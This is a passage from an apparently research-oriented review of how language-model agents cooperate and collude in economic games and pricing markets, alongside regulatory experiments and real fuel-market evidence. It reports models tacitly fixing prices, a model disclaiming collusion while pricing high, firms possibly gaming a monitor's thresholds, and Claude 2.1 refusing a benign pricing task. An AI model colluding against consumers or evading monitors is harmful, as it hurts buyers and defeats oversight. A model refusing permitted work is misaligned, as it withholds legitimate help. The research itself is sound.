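Most proposals were good enough to work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Of the proposed contracts, 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83% of the time and those of the other models between 50% and 67%.

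At least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, except for mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. All the players then signed the winning contract even more often.

An agent that can write these rules can also write rules for a cartel. In the two-seller market, the cartel's mediator differs in only one entry from the mediator for joint delivery, so it is no harder to design or understand.

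### Why reputation did badly

Reputation worked poorly for these models, although in theory it can support the same outcomes. Agents did worse when they could also see the records of their partner's earlier partners, information the theorem relies on. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

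In 58% of their reasoning under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended. Tewolde suggests that mediators and contracts are easier to use because they give agents a simple choice, whereas reputation requires them to interpret a history. The agents also had no way to agree on what counts as good conduct, so a reputation system with a stated norm might do better. Tewolde warns against generalizing the ranking to whole families of mechanisms.

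### A price-fixing game in the benchmark

Price-fixing counts as cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, so results from that game show how well these mechanisms support a cartel. The average payoffs reported by Tewolde and colleagues imply a collusion index of 0.06 without a mechanism, 0.36 with repetition, 0.67 with mediation and 0.71 with contracts. With either kind of reputation, the index is below 0.05. After simulated selection, it is 0 without a mechanism and 1 with repetition, mediation or contracts.

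These figures show that language models can use the mechanisms of a cartel when they benefit from it. But the prompt asked them to choose a number from 2 to 5 and never mentioned prices, sellers or buyers, so the figures don't show whether a model would refuse if it understood that it was fixing prices.

### Contracts in longer tasks

Contracts did best in *CoopEval* but not in the simulated marketplace in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). The marketplace starts with 18 traders, all running the model DeepSeek-V3. Each makes one of three goods and needs the other two. They barter, and a trader can take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen added 16 agents programmed to cheat, in three stages over the 200 rounds.

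Honest traders earned 1,556 on average with a mediator, 1,209 when they could only talk, and 1,130 with contracts. Each contract covered a single trade and had to be proposed, reviewed and signed, and many traders saw its penalty clause as a risk. With contracts, the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717, and traders broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the small difference in earnings between contracts and talk may be chance. The fall in trade is much larger and suggests that contracts appeal less to agents when every deal needs a new one.

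The wording of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, two agents cross a board of coloured squares and may need each other's chips to pay for their moves. They negotiated in conversation and accepted a contract 86% of the time. When a program enforced promises to pay for particular squares, their joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with these contracts and 61% without any. When a judge model interpreted the conversation instead, both finished only 46% of the time, partly because the agents relied on a vague agreement and stopped trading.

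Some contracts were very one-sided. When agents bargained over points on boards where one player could manage alone, 39% of the contracts paid only one of them. Tewolde and colleagues report a similar problem in work by Haupt and colleagues (2024) on contracts between reinforcement-learning agents. Some forms of contract can leave only equilibria that maximize total welfare, but they may divide that welfare very unequally.

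If the two sellers are the only players, a contract of this kind would rule out joint delivery but still allow the cartel, which earns them more in total.

Comparisons of mechanisms also tend to leave out their costs, as *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Mediation is free in both *CoopEval* and Ng and Shen's marketplace. In the marketplace, delegating to the mediator for joint delivery adds 1 to a seller's profit, while delegating to the cartel's mediator adds 2. If each seller had to pay a fee of 1.5 in every round, joint delivery would end but the cartel would still be worthwhile. A regulator that wanted sellers to use its mediator might have to cover the running costs itself.

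### The missing outsider

None of these experiments includes anyone who is affected by a plan but has no part in it. Ivanov and colleagues reward their mediator only with the payoffs of agents that delegate to it, so in the two-seller market it would learn to run the cartel.

In *CoopEval*, everyone affected by a game plays in it. The two later studies have no outsiders either. Ng and Shen measure the welfare of honest traders, but everyone in their market trades. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* has only two players and leaves collusion and coalitions to future work.

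The games also offer only one kind of cooperation at a time, so agents never have to choose between a plan that helps outsiders and a more profitable one that harms them.

### A test with an outsider

A small change to *CoopEval* would offer that choice. Two agents would play the sellers in the three-action market, and would propose, approve and use a mediator under the benchmark's existing procedure. The prompt would add a third party that makes no decisions and receives the consumers' payoff, which is 10 at LL, 11 at JJ and 4 at HH. The experiment would mainly measure how often each mediator wins the vote, and would report the third party's payoff next to the sellers'.

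Both sellers might propose the cartel and have no alternative to vote for, so the experimenter should put one mediator for joint delivery and one for the cartel on every ballot. A selfish seller has no reason to approve both. If its rival will delegate to either mediator, approving only the cartel's can never lower its profit. Votes for joint delivery would then be evidence that an agent gives some weight to the third party's interests, or that it has made a mistake.

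Swapping the third party's payoffs at JJ and HH would separate these explanations. An agent that cares about the third party should switch to H, while one that merely misunderstands the sellers' payoffs should vote as before. Experimenters could also vary the third party's gain to estimate how much weight an agent gives it. In the original market the consumers gain 7, so an agent that chooses joint delivery gives them a weight of at least 1/7. An agent that chose it only once their gain reached 20 would give them a weight of about 1/20.

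Some runs should hide the third party from the agents, and others should describe the actions as prices and deliveries instead of using neutral names. Comparing these runs would show whether agents avoid harming outsiders because they can see the harm or because they recognise price-fixing.

The test should also repeat the simulated selection, because selection may favour agents that harm outsiders. Suppose half the agents approve only the cartel's mediator, half approve only the one for joint delivery, and all of them delegate to whichever wins. When agents of different types meet, the vote is tied and each earns 3.5 on average. Agents that favour the cartel earn 0.5 more than those that favour joint delivery, whichever type they meet, so selection eventually removes the joint-delivery agents. If HH counts as full cooperation, the sellers' score would rise from 0.75 to 1.00 while consumer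 surplus fell from 7.5 to 4.

Agents that favour joint delivery would do better if they also refused to delegate to the cartel's mediator. Whenever that mediator won a tied vote, both sellers would end up at LL with 2 each, so each would average 2.5 when the two kinds of agent met. Selection would then favour the agents that refuse, provided they started as more than three-quarters of the population.

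## Experiments: language-model sellers under warnings, penalties and new competitors

Language-model sellers can also keep prices high without a mediator, a contract or any messages between them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by warning the sellers, cutting their profits when prices are high, and adding competitors.

### High prices without an instruction to collude

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. A separate agent set each seller's price in each of 300 rounds. Each agent received its cost per unit, a price above which nobody would buy, and the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The agents could not send messages. Because the model retains nothing between rounds, each agent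 wrote notes that it received in the next round.

Both agents had prompts instructing them to maximise long-run profit and explore many pricing strategies. A cautious version of the prompt added that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. An exploratory version allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a seller who undercuts a competitor usually sells more.

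The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The exploratory prompt produced an average price of 1.69, a collusion index of about 0.48. The cautious prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to joint profits close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes every time, so the gap in prices did not come from a difference in knowledge.

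The agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. To test this, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked the agent for a new price. The price rose by 0.04 on average, about 9% of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

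Instructions can also fail to have the effect theory predicts. Impatient sellers should find it harder to collude, so another version of the exploratory prompt told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. Asking a model about its intentions isn't a reliable check either. GPT-4 said it would not help sellers collude.

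Newer models still raise prices. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the cautious prompt. The average price was 1.79, which gives a collusion index of 0.70 measured by price and 0.43 by profit. They also cite their own later work, which found the same tendency to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models, and an Andon Labs test in which models used their ability to communicate to collude.

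### A warning and a hidden penalty

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and then tried three interventions, with seven runs for each prompt. A negative index means the average price was below the competitive level.

| | Average price, cautious prompt | Collusion index, cautious prompt | Runs above the competitive price, cautious prompt | Collusion index, exploratory prompt |
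|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Randomly pricing entrant | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The last row uses different competitive and monopoly prices, because a third seller changes both.

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. Agents faced no penalty for ignoring it. The warning cut the index by more than half under the cautious prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The warning also narrowed the gap between the two prompts from 0.74 to 0.29. About a quarter of that narrowing came from higher prices under the exploratory prompt.

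The damages follow Harrington's idea that a penalty should grow with the overcharge, measured here as the price above the competitive level times the units sold. The regulator keeps a running total X for each seller:

X = 0.9 × previous X + 0.15 × this round's overcharge.

It then calculates a probability of detection, φ. Let z be the average collusion index over the last 25 rounds and r any rise in the index since the previous round. From round 25 onwards,

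φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, z − 0.2) + 0.5 × r, up to a maximum of 1.

Each round, the regulator subtracts the expected penalty, φX, from the seller's profit, so the seller loses a small amount every round instead of occasionally paying a large fine.

If prices stay constant, X settles at 1.5 times the overcharge per round. At the monopoly price, each seller would earn 33.7 before the penalty and 17.4 after it, less than the 22.3 it would earn at the competitive price. The penalty is much lighter at moderate prices. If both sellers charged 1.65, each would earn 28.9 and keep 26.9. That is roughly the most they could keep together at a constant price, and it corresponds to an index of 0.39.

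The sellers in the experiment ended at 0.08, so they missed a more profitable price that the penalty still allowed. Better sellers might find it, and the same damages would then restrain them less. Garra presents the settings as reasonable but not optimal, so a regulator could choose stricter ones.

Nobody told the sellers about the penalty, and Garra found no clear sign that they had noticed it when he searched their notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine". A more careful agent could have noticed, because it knew its price, cost and sales and could have calculated its expected profit. The experiment tests whether agents learn from lower profits, not how they would respond to a published law. A published law might deter sellers before they had paid any penalty, but it would also make it easier to find the most profitable price under the penalty.

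With seven runs per prompt, chance could explain some of the differences. Garra tested whether results differed significantly between the two prompts within each condition, but did not test the interventions against the unregulated market. If damages had no effect, a split at least as uneven as seven of seven runs against three of seven would still occur about 7% of the time. The evidence that damages work better than a warning is even weaker.

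### Adding a competitor

The third intervention added a seller that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in each round, regardless of what the others did. This gave buyers another product to choose from, which would lower prices even if the other two sellers coordinated as well as before. The new seller may also have made it harder for them to coordinate. The experiment cannot separate these two possible effects.

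The entrant lowers the competitive price for the two language-model sellers from 1.47 to 1.39, and their joint monopoly price from 1.93 to 1.56. If the sellers had kept their index of 0.57 on this new scale, they would have charged about 1.49. By this rough calculation, ordinary competition would account for 0.24 of the fall in price from 1.73, and weaker coordination for the other 0.16. The sellers' average price was only 0.06 below the new competitive price, but the index fell to −0.37 because the competitive and monopoly prices were now so close together.

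Other evidence suggests that coordination weakened. Under the cautious prompt, the two sellers' prices no longer followed each other from one round to the next. Across both prompts, the agents mentioned price wars in their notes 160 times with the entrant, 503 times with the warning and 670 times with damages.

An entrant that runs on a language model may join the cartel instead. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put two to five sellers in the same kind of market. The sellers used a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, and there were ten runs for each number of sellers. The study compares every price with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns use the study's demand formula to correct for this.

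| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Competitive price for this number | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 0.26 |

Adding a third seller made buyers worse off, because all three settled on the full cartel price. With five sellers, prices never settled, which Keppo and colleagues count as a failure to collude. The table gives the average of the lowest price in the final round, which was still 15% above what five competing sellers would charge.

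Garra's entrant could not join a cartel because it did not respond to anyone. A Q-learning seller had a similar effect when Keppo and colleagues paired it with a language model. Prices never settled and ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning seller had stopped learning, and 8% above if it was still learning. When they paired the model with a smaller version of itself, prices took longer to settle but were still 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

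A regulator that wanted to copy Garra's entrant would need a real business with goods to sell. It would also have to keep that business from responding to its rivals, even when the business could earn more by joining them.

### Hiding prices from one seller

Keppo and colleagues also hid the other seller's past prices from one of two agents. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58, and the collusion index from 0.73 to 0.23. The agent without the data held its price steady even when its rival tried to raise prices. The rival then stopped trying and undercut it slightly.

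The same restriction had less effect on GPT-5 Mini, a more capable model. Its average price fell from 2.31 to 2.09, still above the monopoly price. The study did not test a market where neither seller can see the other's prices, which is what a general ban on sharing price data would aim to create.

### Public rules with automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a more elaborate system of enforcement. Two firms each decide how much of products A and B to make. The first firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the second firm's costs are reversed. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs.

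The first condition had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited the firms from coordinating output, dividing the products between themselves or restricting output to raise prices. It said their decisions might be monitored, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.

The third condition added a public *governance graph*, a file that lists a firm's possible standings and the permitted moves between them. A firm begins in good standing and can move to a warning, then to fines and finally to suspension. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of \$200, and a suspended firm cannot produce for several rounds. Firms can return to good standing, for example by earning good-conduct credits that reduce their fines.

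One program, the Oracle, detects suspicious conduct, and another, the Controller, imposes sanctions. The Oracle is ordinary software that applies fixed thresholds to public market data. It looks for firms that change output together, firms whose output becomes unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrate on one product. When it finds enough evidence, it opens a case and requests the move specified by the rules in the file. The Controller checks that the file allows the move, applies the sanction and records it in a permanent log. Every round, each firm receives a notice with both firms' standings and advice on how to recover.

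The main outcome was a "collusion tier" from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written prohibitions | Graph with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini against itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast against itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash against itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

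Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibitions had almost no effect on average, partly because Grok's tier fell while GPT-5 Mini's rose. The threat of fines was not enough by itself, since the Controller issued 427 fines and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or sanction.

Two features of the design favour enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues screened several versions of the fines and credits, chose the one that best reduced severe cases, and then collected new data with it. They describe no similar search for the best-worded prohibition. The notices also gave firms specific advice in every round, such as to diversify across products, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the fines from those of better instructions.

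### Market division and consumer harm

The collusion tier is based on how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium. It does not measure prices, so two very different outcomes can receive the same tier. The table applies the study's demand formula, in which a product's price is 100 minus half the units sold. It lists each firm's output with its cheaper product first.

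| Output of each firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competitive equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (full cartel) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 | 4 |

The last two rows both count as severe collusion, though consumers lose a third of their surplus in the cartel and gain a third in the last row. They gain there because the firms produce more and each mostly makes what it can produce cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Lin and colleagues in which language models often did settle at about 80 and 5.

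The fall in the tier therefore shows that the firms divided the market less, but not that consumers benefited. Firms' total profits fell by 16% under enforcement, but that figure includes the fines they paid. The Oracle also monitors the same two features that determine the tier, so firms may have learned to avoid triggering it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming. Reporting consumer surplus would show whether it happened.

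### An instruction that worked

In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient GPT-5 Mini sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. When the prompt told them to avoid collusion, without saying how, they charged 29% less. Each figure comes from five runs.

Normal competition does not explain the low prices, because either seller could have more than tripled its profit by raising its own price to about 1.33, even if its rival did not raise its price. At the average price of 1.04, barely above the cost of 1, each seller would earn about 2.2 per round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. GPT-5 Mini also priced this low without the instruction when its prompt told it to ignore future profits. The instruction seems to have moved the model from one extreme to the other.

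GPT-5 Mini is also the model whose collusion tier rose under the written prohibitions in *Institutional AI*. Differences between the markets probably explain some of this disagreement. A seller that chooses only a price can obey an instruction not to collude by charging less, but a firm that chooses two quantities has a harder task, especially because the prohibitions also told it to maximise its own profit. If its rival produces 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, a firm acting alone earns most by producing 57.5 units of its cheaper product and 10 of the other. That is specialised enough to count as severe collusion, so the firm cannot both maximise its profit and obey the prohibition on colluding.

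The outcome measures also differ. A firm that obeyed the ban on restricting output might expand production of its cheaper product. This would lower prices, which Keppo and colleagues measured, but could raise the collusion tier. GPT-5 Mini might therefore have responded to the prohibitions in a way that helped consumers and still scored worse. Testing the same instruction in both markets, with consumer surplus as the outcome, would help settle this.

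Keppo and colleagues point out that even if an instruction works, firms may have no reason to include it and regulators may be unable to check whether they have. The profits above show how strongly firms would be tempted to leave it out. Enforced penalties do not depend on firms' cooperation, which is a good reason to prefer them, although there is still little evidence that they work better. But Garra's damages use the exact competitive and monopoly prices, and the Oracle's thresholds come from similar calculations, so a real regulator would have to estimate these values.

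### The effect on useful cooperation

None of the four studies tests whether an intervention preserves cooperation that helps outsiders. The pricing experiments, like the earlier simulations, offer no opportunity for such cooperation. In *Institutional AI*, it can be useful for each firm to make the goods it can produce cheaply, but the rules discourage this.

The interventions would probably affect joint delivery (JJ) in different ways. Garra's damages would not affect it, because sellers that share vans still charge the low price, so there is no overcharge. An entrant would not stop two sellers from sharing vans, although it might take some of the sales that make sharing worthwhile. The Oracle could misclassify joint delivery as collusion, because if better delivery raised both sellers' sales, they would increase output together, which is one of the patterns it checks for.

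The effect of a warning or instruction would depend on what the model counts as collusion. A cautious model might refuse any agreement with a rival, even one to share vans. Fish and colleagues saw an extreme case of this caution while choosing a model for their experiment. They asked Claude 2.1 to set prices for a seller with no competitors, and two of its three runs ended early because it refused. In one refusal, it said its advice could be used to manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

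## Observed markets: what happened when price information was opened or restricted

Governments have changed how much sellers of fuel, concrete, groceries and shipping can see of one another's prices. People set most of the prices in these markets, so the results do not transfer directly to AI agents, but they show whether the effects predicted by theory are large enough to matter. Most of the rules made prices more visible, so they test the case for secrecy by showing what happens when there is less of it.

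### A city that publishes tomorrow's petrol prices

Since January 2001, petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, have followed a rule called FuelWatch. Each station sends the state government its next day's price by 2 pm, and the government puts all the prices online from 2:30 pm. The station must then charge that price for 24 hours from 6 am the next morning. All stations therefore change prices at the same time, and each can see what every rival charges.

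In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied 1.6 million daily prices from the rule's first 14 years. Prices in Perth move in cycles, with a sharp rise on one day and small cuts on the days that follow. Until 2009, the timing and size of these changes varied. BP, the largest retailer, then led the market to a fixed pattern in which prices jumped every Thursday and fell by 2 cents a litre on each of the next six days.

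BP seems to have done this through prices alone. It raised prices at some of its stations on Wednesdays, and the other large chains usually charged exactly the same price on Thursday. When a price war disrupted the cycle, BP moved its own increases to Thursday for one week, and its main rivals did the same the week after. In six later weeks it skipped its Wednesday increases, apparently to test whether the others would raise prices without it. By August 2012 BP had stopped raising prices ahead of the others, but the Thursday increases continued.

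The average margin more than doubled, from 4.9 Australian cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.0 afterwards. Margins grew in other Australian cities too. Relative to those cities, Perth's rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on the period and the weeks included. The stations kept their margins high despite a strong incentive to undercut each other. Byrne and de Roos cite estimates implying that a station could raise its daily sales by about 20% by cutting its price 1%.

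The study cannot rule out that the companies also talked to one another. It also does not measure the effect of FuelWatch itself, which had been in force for nine years when margins began to rise sharply. The rule gave stations nearly perfect information about their rivals from the start, but the stations still had to find a plan they would all follow.

Conjeaud and colleagues describe a long dispute between Australia's competition authority and academic economists over whether FuelWatch raised prices. They say most academic work points to higher prices and tacit collusion. The two papers they cite on the dispute date from 2008, and the later rise in margins can't resolve a disagreement about the rule's early years.

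### When buyers learn more than sellers

In 2013, Germany began requiring fuel stations to report every price change in real time to a Market Transparency Unit, which passes the data to apps and websites for drivers. It did not require stations to change their prices at the same time.

Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones, which had been under a similar rule since 2007. They weighted the French stations so that price trends in the two countries matched before the reform. After the reform, German prices fell relative to French prices by 2.7% for petrol and 1.8% for diesel. The effect shrank to between 1% and 2% after about five months.

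Margins at 5 pm fell by about 3 euro cents a litre on petrol and 2 on diesel. These are large changes for the stations, because most of the price of fuel is tax and crude oil, and the average gross margin had been about 11 cents. Industry figures without the French comparison suggest a smaller fall of 1 to 2 cents.

The German prices from before the reform come from drivers who reported them to an app. If stations had also used the app to advertise low prices, the true fall would be larger than the estimate. Results were similar for stations near the French border and in a comparison with the rest of the European Union.

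Sellers learned little from the reform, because the big chains already required their stations to check local competitors' prices several times a day. Drivers had known much less, and a comparison of petrol and diesel suggests that this mattered. The same stations sell both fuels, but petrol prices fell further. Petrol drivers had more to learn, since diesel drivers cover about twice the distance and already followed prices more closely. Prices also dropped again where local radio began announcing the cheapest stations.

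*The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* finds that Israeli supermarket prices fell by 4% to 5% after chains had to publish them, and that prices declined as more shoppers used comparison websites.

### When sellers learn more than buyers

Industrial buyers often negotiate discounts that a seller's rivals never hear about. Denmark exposed such discounts when it published the prices customers had actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. Montag reports that the policy raised prices and that Denmark soon repealed it. Montag and colleagues, citing a 1997 study by Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, think prices probably rose because producers could now see when a rival undercut them. Higher costs or a building boom could also explain such a rise.

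Chile offers a better comparison because its government put fuel prices online in stages. Luco (2019) found that disclosure raised margins by 9% on average. Margins rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for low prices. Disclosure can thus help sellers coordinate in some towns while helping buyers in others.

### Making stations raise prices together

In April 2026 Germany added a rule that fuel stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they may still cut them at any time. Prices were still published in real time, so the change comes closer to isolating the effect of simultaneous increases than a comparison between countries does.

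Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, conclude that the rule made prices easier to compare but raised average margins. Their data cover about 15,000 stations for two weeks before and two weeks after the change. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, a press release from one of the two institutes behind the study, puts the increase in petrol margins at 6 cents a litre. The effect on diesel was unclear because the war with Iran had made diesel prices volatile. Small and independent stations raised their margins more than the big brands did, which one would not expect if large chains were leading the increases as BP did in Perth.

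Another explanation requires no coordination. *Spritpreisregel verfehlt Wirkung an der Zapfsäule* (2026), a news report on the rule, describes the argument that a station allowed only one price increase a day will add a buffer to its noon price in case its costs rise over the next 24 hours.

Later figures do not distinguish between the two explanations. The Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a quarterly report by Germany's competition authority, finds that prices jump about 7.3% at noon and that nearly 80% of the jump disappears by 6 pm. It estimates that petrol margins in May and June were almost 2 cents higher than in the first quarter, but a temporary fuel tax cut applied in exactly those months, and stations did not pass all of it on.

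Austria has limited fuel stations to one price increase a day since 2011. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) finds that petrol prices fell at first, but that later transparency measures cancelled the gain and eventually led to higher prices. Having stations raise prices at the same time therefore doesn't reliably make fuel more expensive, and two weeks of German data from during a war are not enough to show that it did in Germany.

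### Stopping announcements

Container shipping is the one case here in which a regulator restricted information. Idowu and colleagues report that shipping lines publicly announced future price increases they were free to drop. The European Commission treated the announcements as signals between competitors. In 2016 it settled the case without fines, and the lines had to stop publishing non-binding pricing plans.

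A non-binding announcement lets a line propose a cartel price with little risk. The line can announce an increase, wait to see whether its rivals announce the same one, and withdraw it without losing a customer if they don't. If it had to charge the price it announced, it would risk losing business.

Evidence from Perth suggests that this risk will not always be enough. Every price on FuelWatch is binding, yet in 2009 BP spent four months charging 10% to 15% more than its rivals for two days of each week while it tried to lead them. That attempt failed, but BP succeeded the following year. Idowu and colleagues give no figures for freight rates after the settlement, and fuel costs and trade volumes would make it hard to attribute any change in rates to the settlement. The settlement shows that a regulator can restrict announcements while leaving actual prices visible to customers, but it doesn't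 show how much customers gain.

### What separates the cases

| Market | What became public | Who probably learned most | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perth fuel | Next day's binding prices | Buyers and sellers | Margins rose after nine years |
| German fuel, 2013 | Current prices | Buyers | Prices fell |
| Israeli supermarkets | Shop prices | Buyers | Prices fell |
| Danish concrete | Prices already paid | Sellers | Prices rose |
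| Chilean fuel | Station prices | Sellers, where drivers search little | Margins rose on average |

These results are best explained by who learns something new from the price information. In the published version of their study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) conclude that disclosure works better when buyers know little beforehand, when there are many sellers and when publicity campaigns draw attention to the data. A regulator that hid prices from everyone to disrupt a cartel could lose gains like those in Germany and Israel.

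Publishing only some prices may help. Martin's *Market transparency and consumer search* estimates a model of the German fuel market in which drivers do best if the price website lists only the cheapest 20% of stations, spending 1.5% less than they would with a full list. Such a list would make it harder to lead a price rise the way BP did, because a station that raised its price would drop off the list. But a price cut would appear at once, so rivals could still punish it.

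The age of published prices matters less than one might expect. Prices fell in Germany, which published them live, and rose in Denmark, which published old ones. A delay of a few months does little to deter patient firms from colluding. If the two sellers in the example valued next year's profit at 90% of this year's, their cartel would survive even if each took several years to notice a price cut. The simulations in which average prices prevented punishment used algorithms with very little memory, whereas firms with accounting departments keep records.

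The evidence on simultaneous price changes is the hardest to interpret. Conjeaud and colleagues contrast Perth, where stations change prices at the same time, with Germany, where in 2013 they did not. But German sellers were also well informed before the reform, so the contrast has more than one explanation. The two studies also disagree about whether simultaneous pricing helps or hinders sellers in reaching high prices. In the simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, simple algorithms need simultaneous updates to return to high prices together. Byrne and de Roos treat simultaneous pricing as an obstacle that Perth's stations overcame, because a station that raises its price alone must keep that price for a day. Both could be right, because BP reached high prices by raising its own first and waiting for others to follow, which the simulated algorithms cannot do.

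### From human sellers to AI agents

Germany's fuel market also provides evidence on pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that stations' margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms, but only in markets with more than one station. If the software had raised margins merely by predicting demand better, stations without a local competitor should have gained too, so the result points to weaker competition. The study doesn't show whether the algorithms learned to punish price cuts or just matched them so quickly that cutting prices stopped being worthwhile.

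This finding makes the German reform a less certain guide to the future. Live price data helped drivers in 2013, when sellers had little to learn from it. A seller's software can now use the same data to get every rival's current price within moments, and access to current prices sustained punishment in the simulations. Nobody has yet measured whether the reform would still lower prices if algorithms set most of them.

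Buyers will have agents too. Byrne and de Roos estimate that only 10% to 15% of Perth's fuel shoppers use the FuelWatch site on a given day. An agent that checked every station before each purchase would make undercutting more profitable, and the results from Chile suggest that transparency would then be more likely to lower prices. The outcome could depend on whether buyers or sellers adopt capable agents first.

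Human markets are a poor guide to how fast agents might coordinate. BP needed more than three years of signals and tests to establish its pattern. An agent that already knows how price leadership works could propose a pattern on its first day, and agents that can change prices every minute could test it within hours. FuelWatch's limit of one price per station per day would slow them down, but a chain with many stations could still run many tests at once.

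Coordination between agents might also be harder to detect. Byrne and de Roos think BP chose Thursdays and 2-cent cuts because a simple pattern is easy for rivals to learn and makes cheating obvious. It was also easy to see in the data. Agents could follow a schedule that depended on dozens of variables and looked like ordinary responses to cost and demand. An authority that searched only for patterns as regular as Perth's could miss it, even with a complete record of prices.

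## Practice: intermediaries between competitors and who controls them

Software companies already collect competitors' confidential data and advise each of them on price. Electricity system operators decide every few minutes how much each competing power plant will produce. The pricing software has led to a series of antitrust suits in the US, while system operators serve about two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. Both kinds of intermediary have a great deal of information about competitors, so they differ mainly in who controls them and what they are supposed to achieve.

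### Software that recommended rents

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The federal government sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) is a court filing that explains the later settlement. It alleges that two of RealPage's products used competing landlords' confidential records, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to each landlord.

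The government also objected to how the software set rents. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' data, but it could recommend rents above the ceiling and never below the floor. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a building had filled its target number of apartments of a given type. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) notes that RealPage made rejecting one slow and encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically.

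An adviser alone could not move the two sellers in the example away from the low price (L) in a single encounter. Automatic acceptance makes an adviser more like a mediator, because a landlord then has to act to leave the plan. RealPage also dealt with the same landlords over many years, which gave them time to learn that others were following its advice.

### What the settlements changed

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting liability. The government received eight public comments on the settlement and kept the terms unchanged (Department of Justice, *Response to Public Comments*, 2026). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

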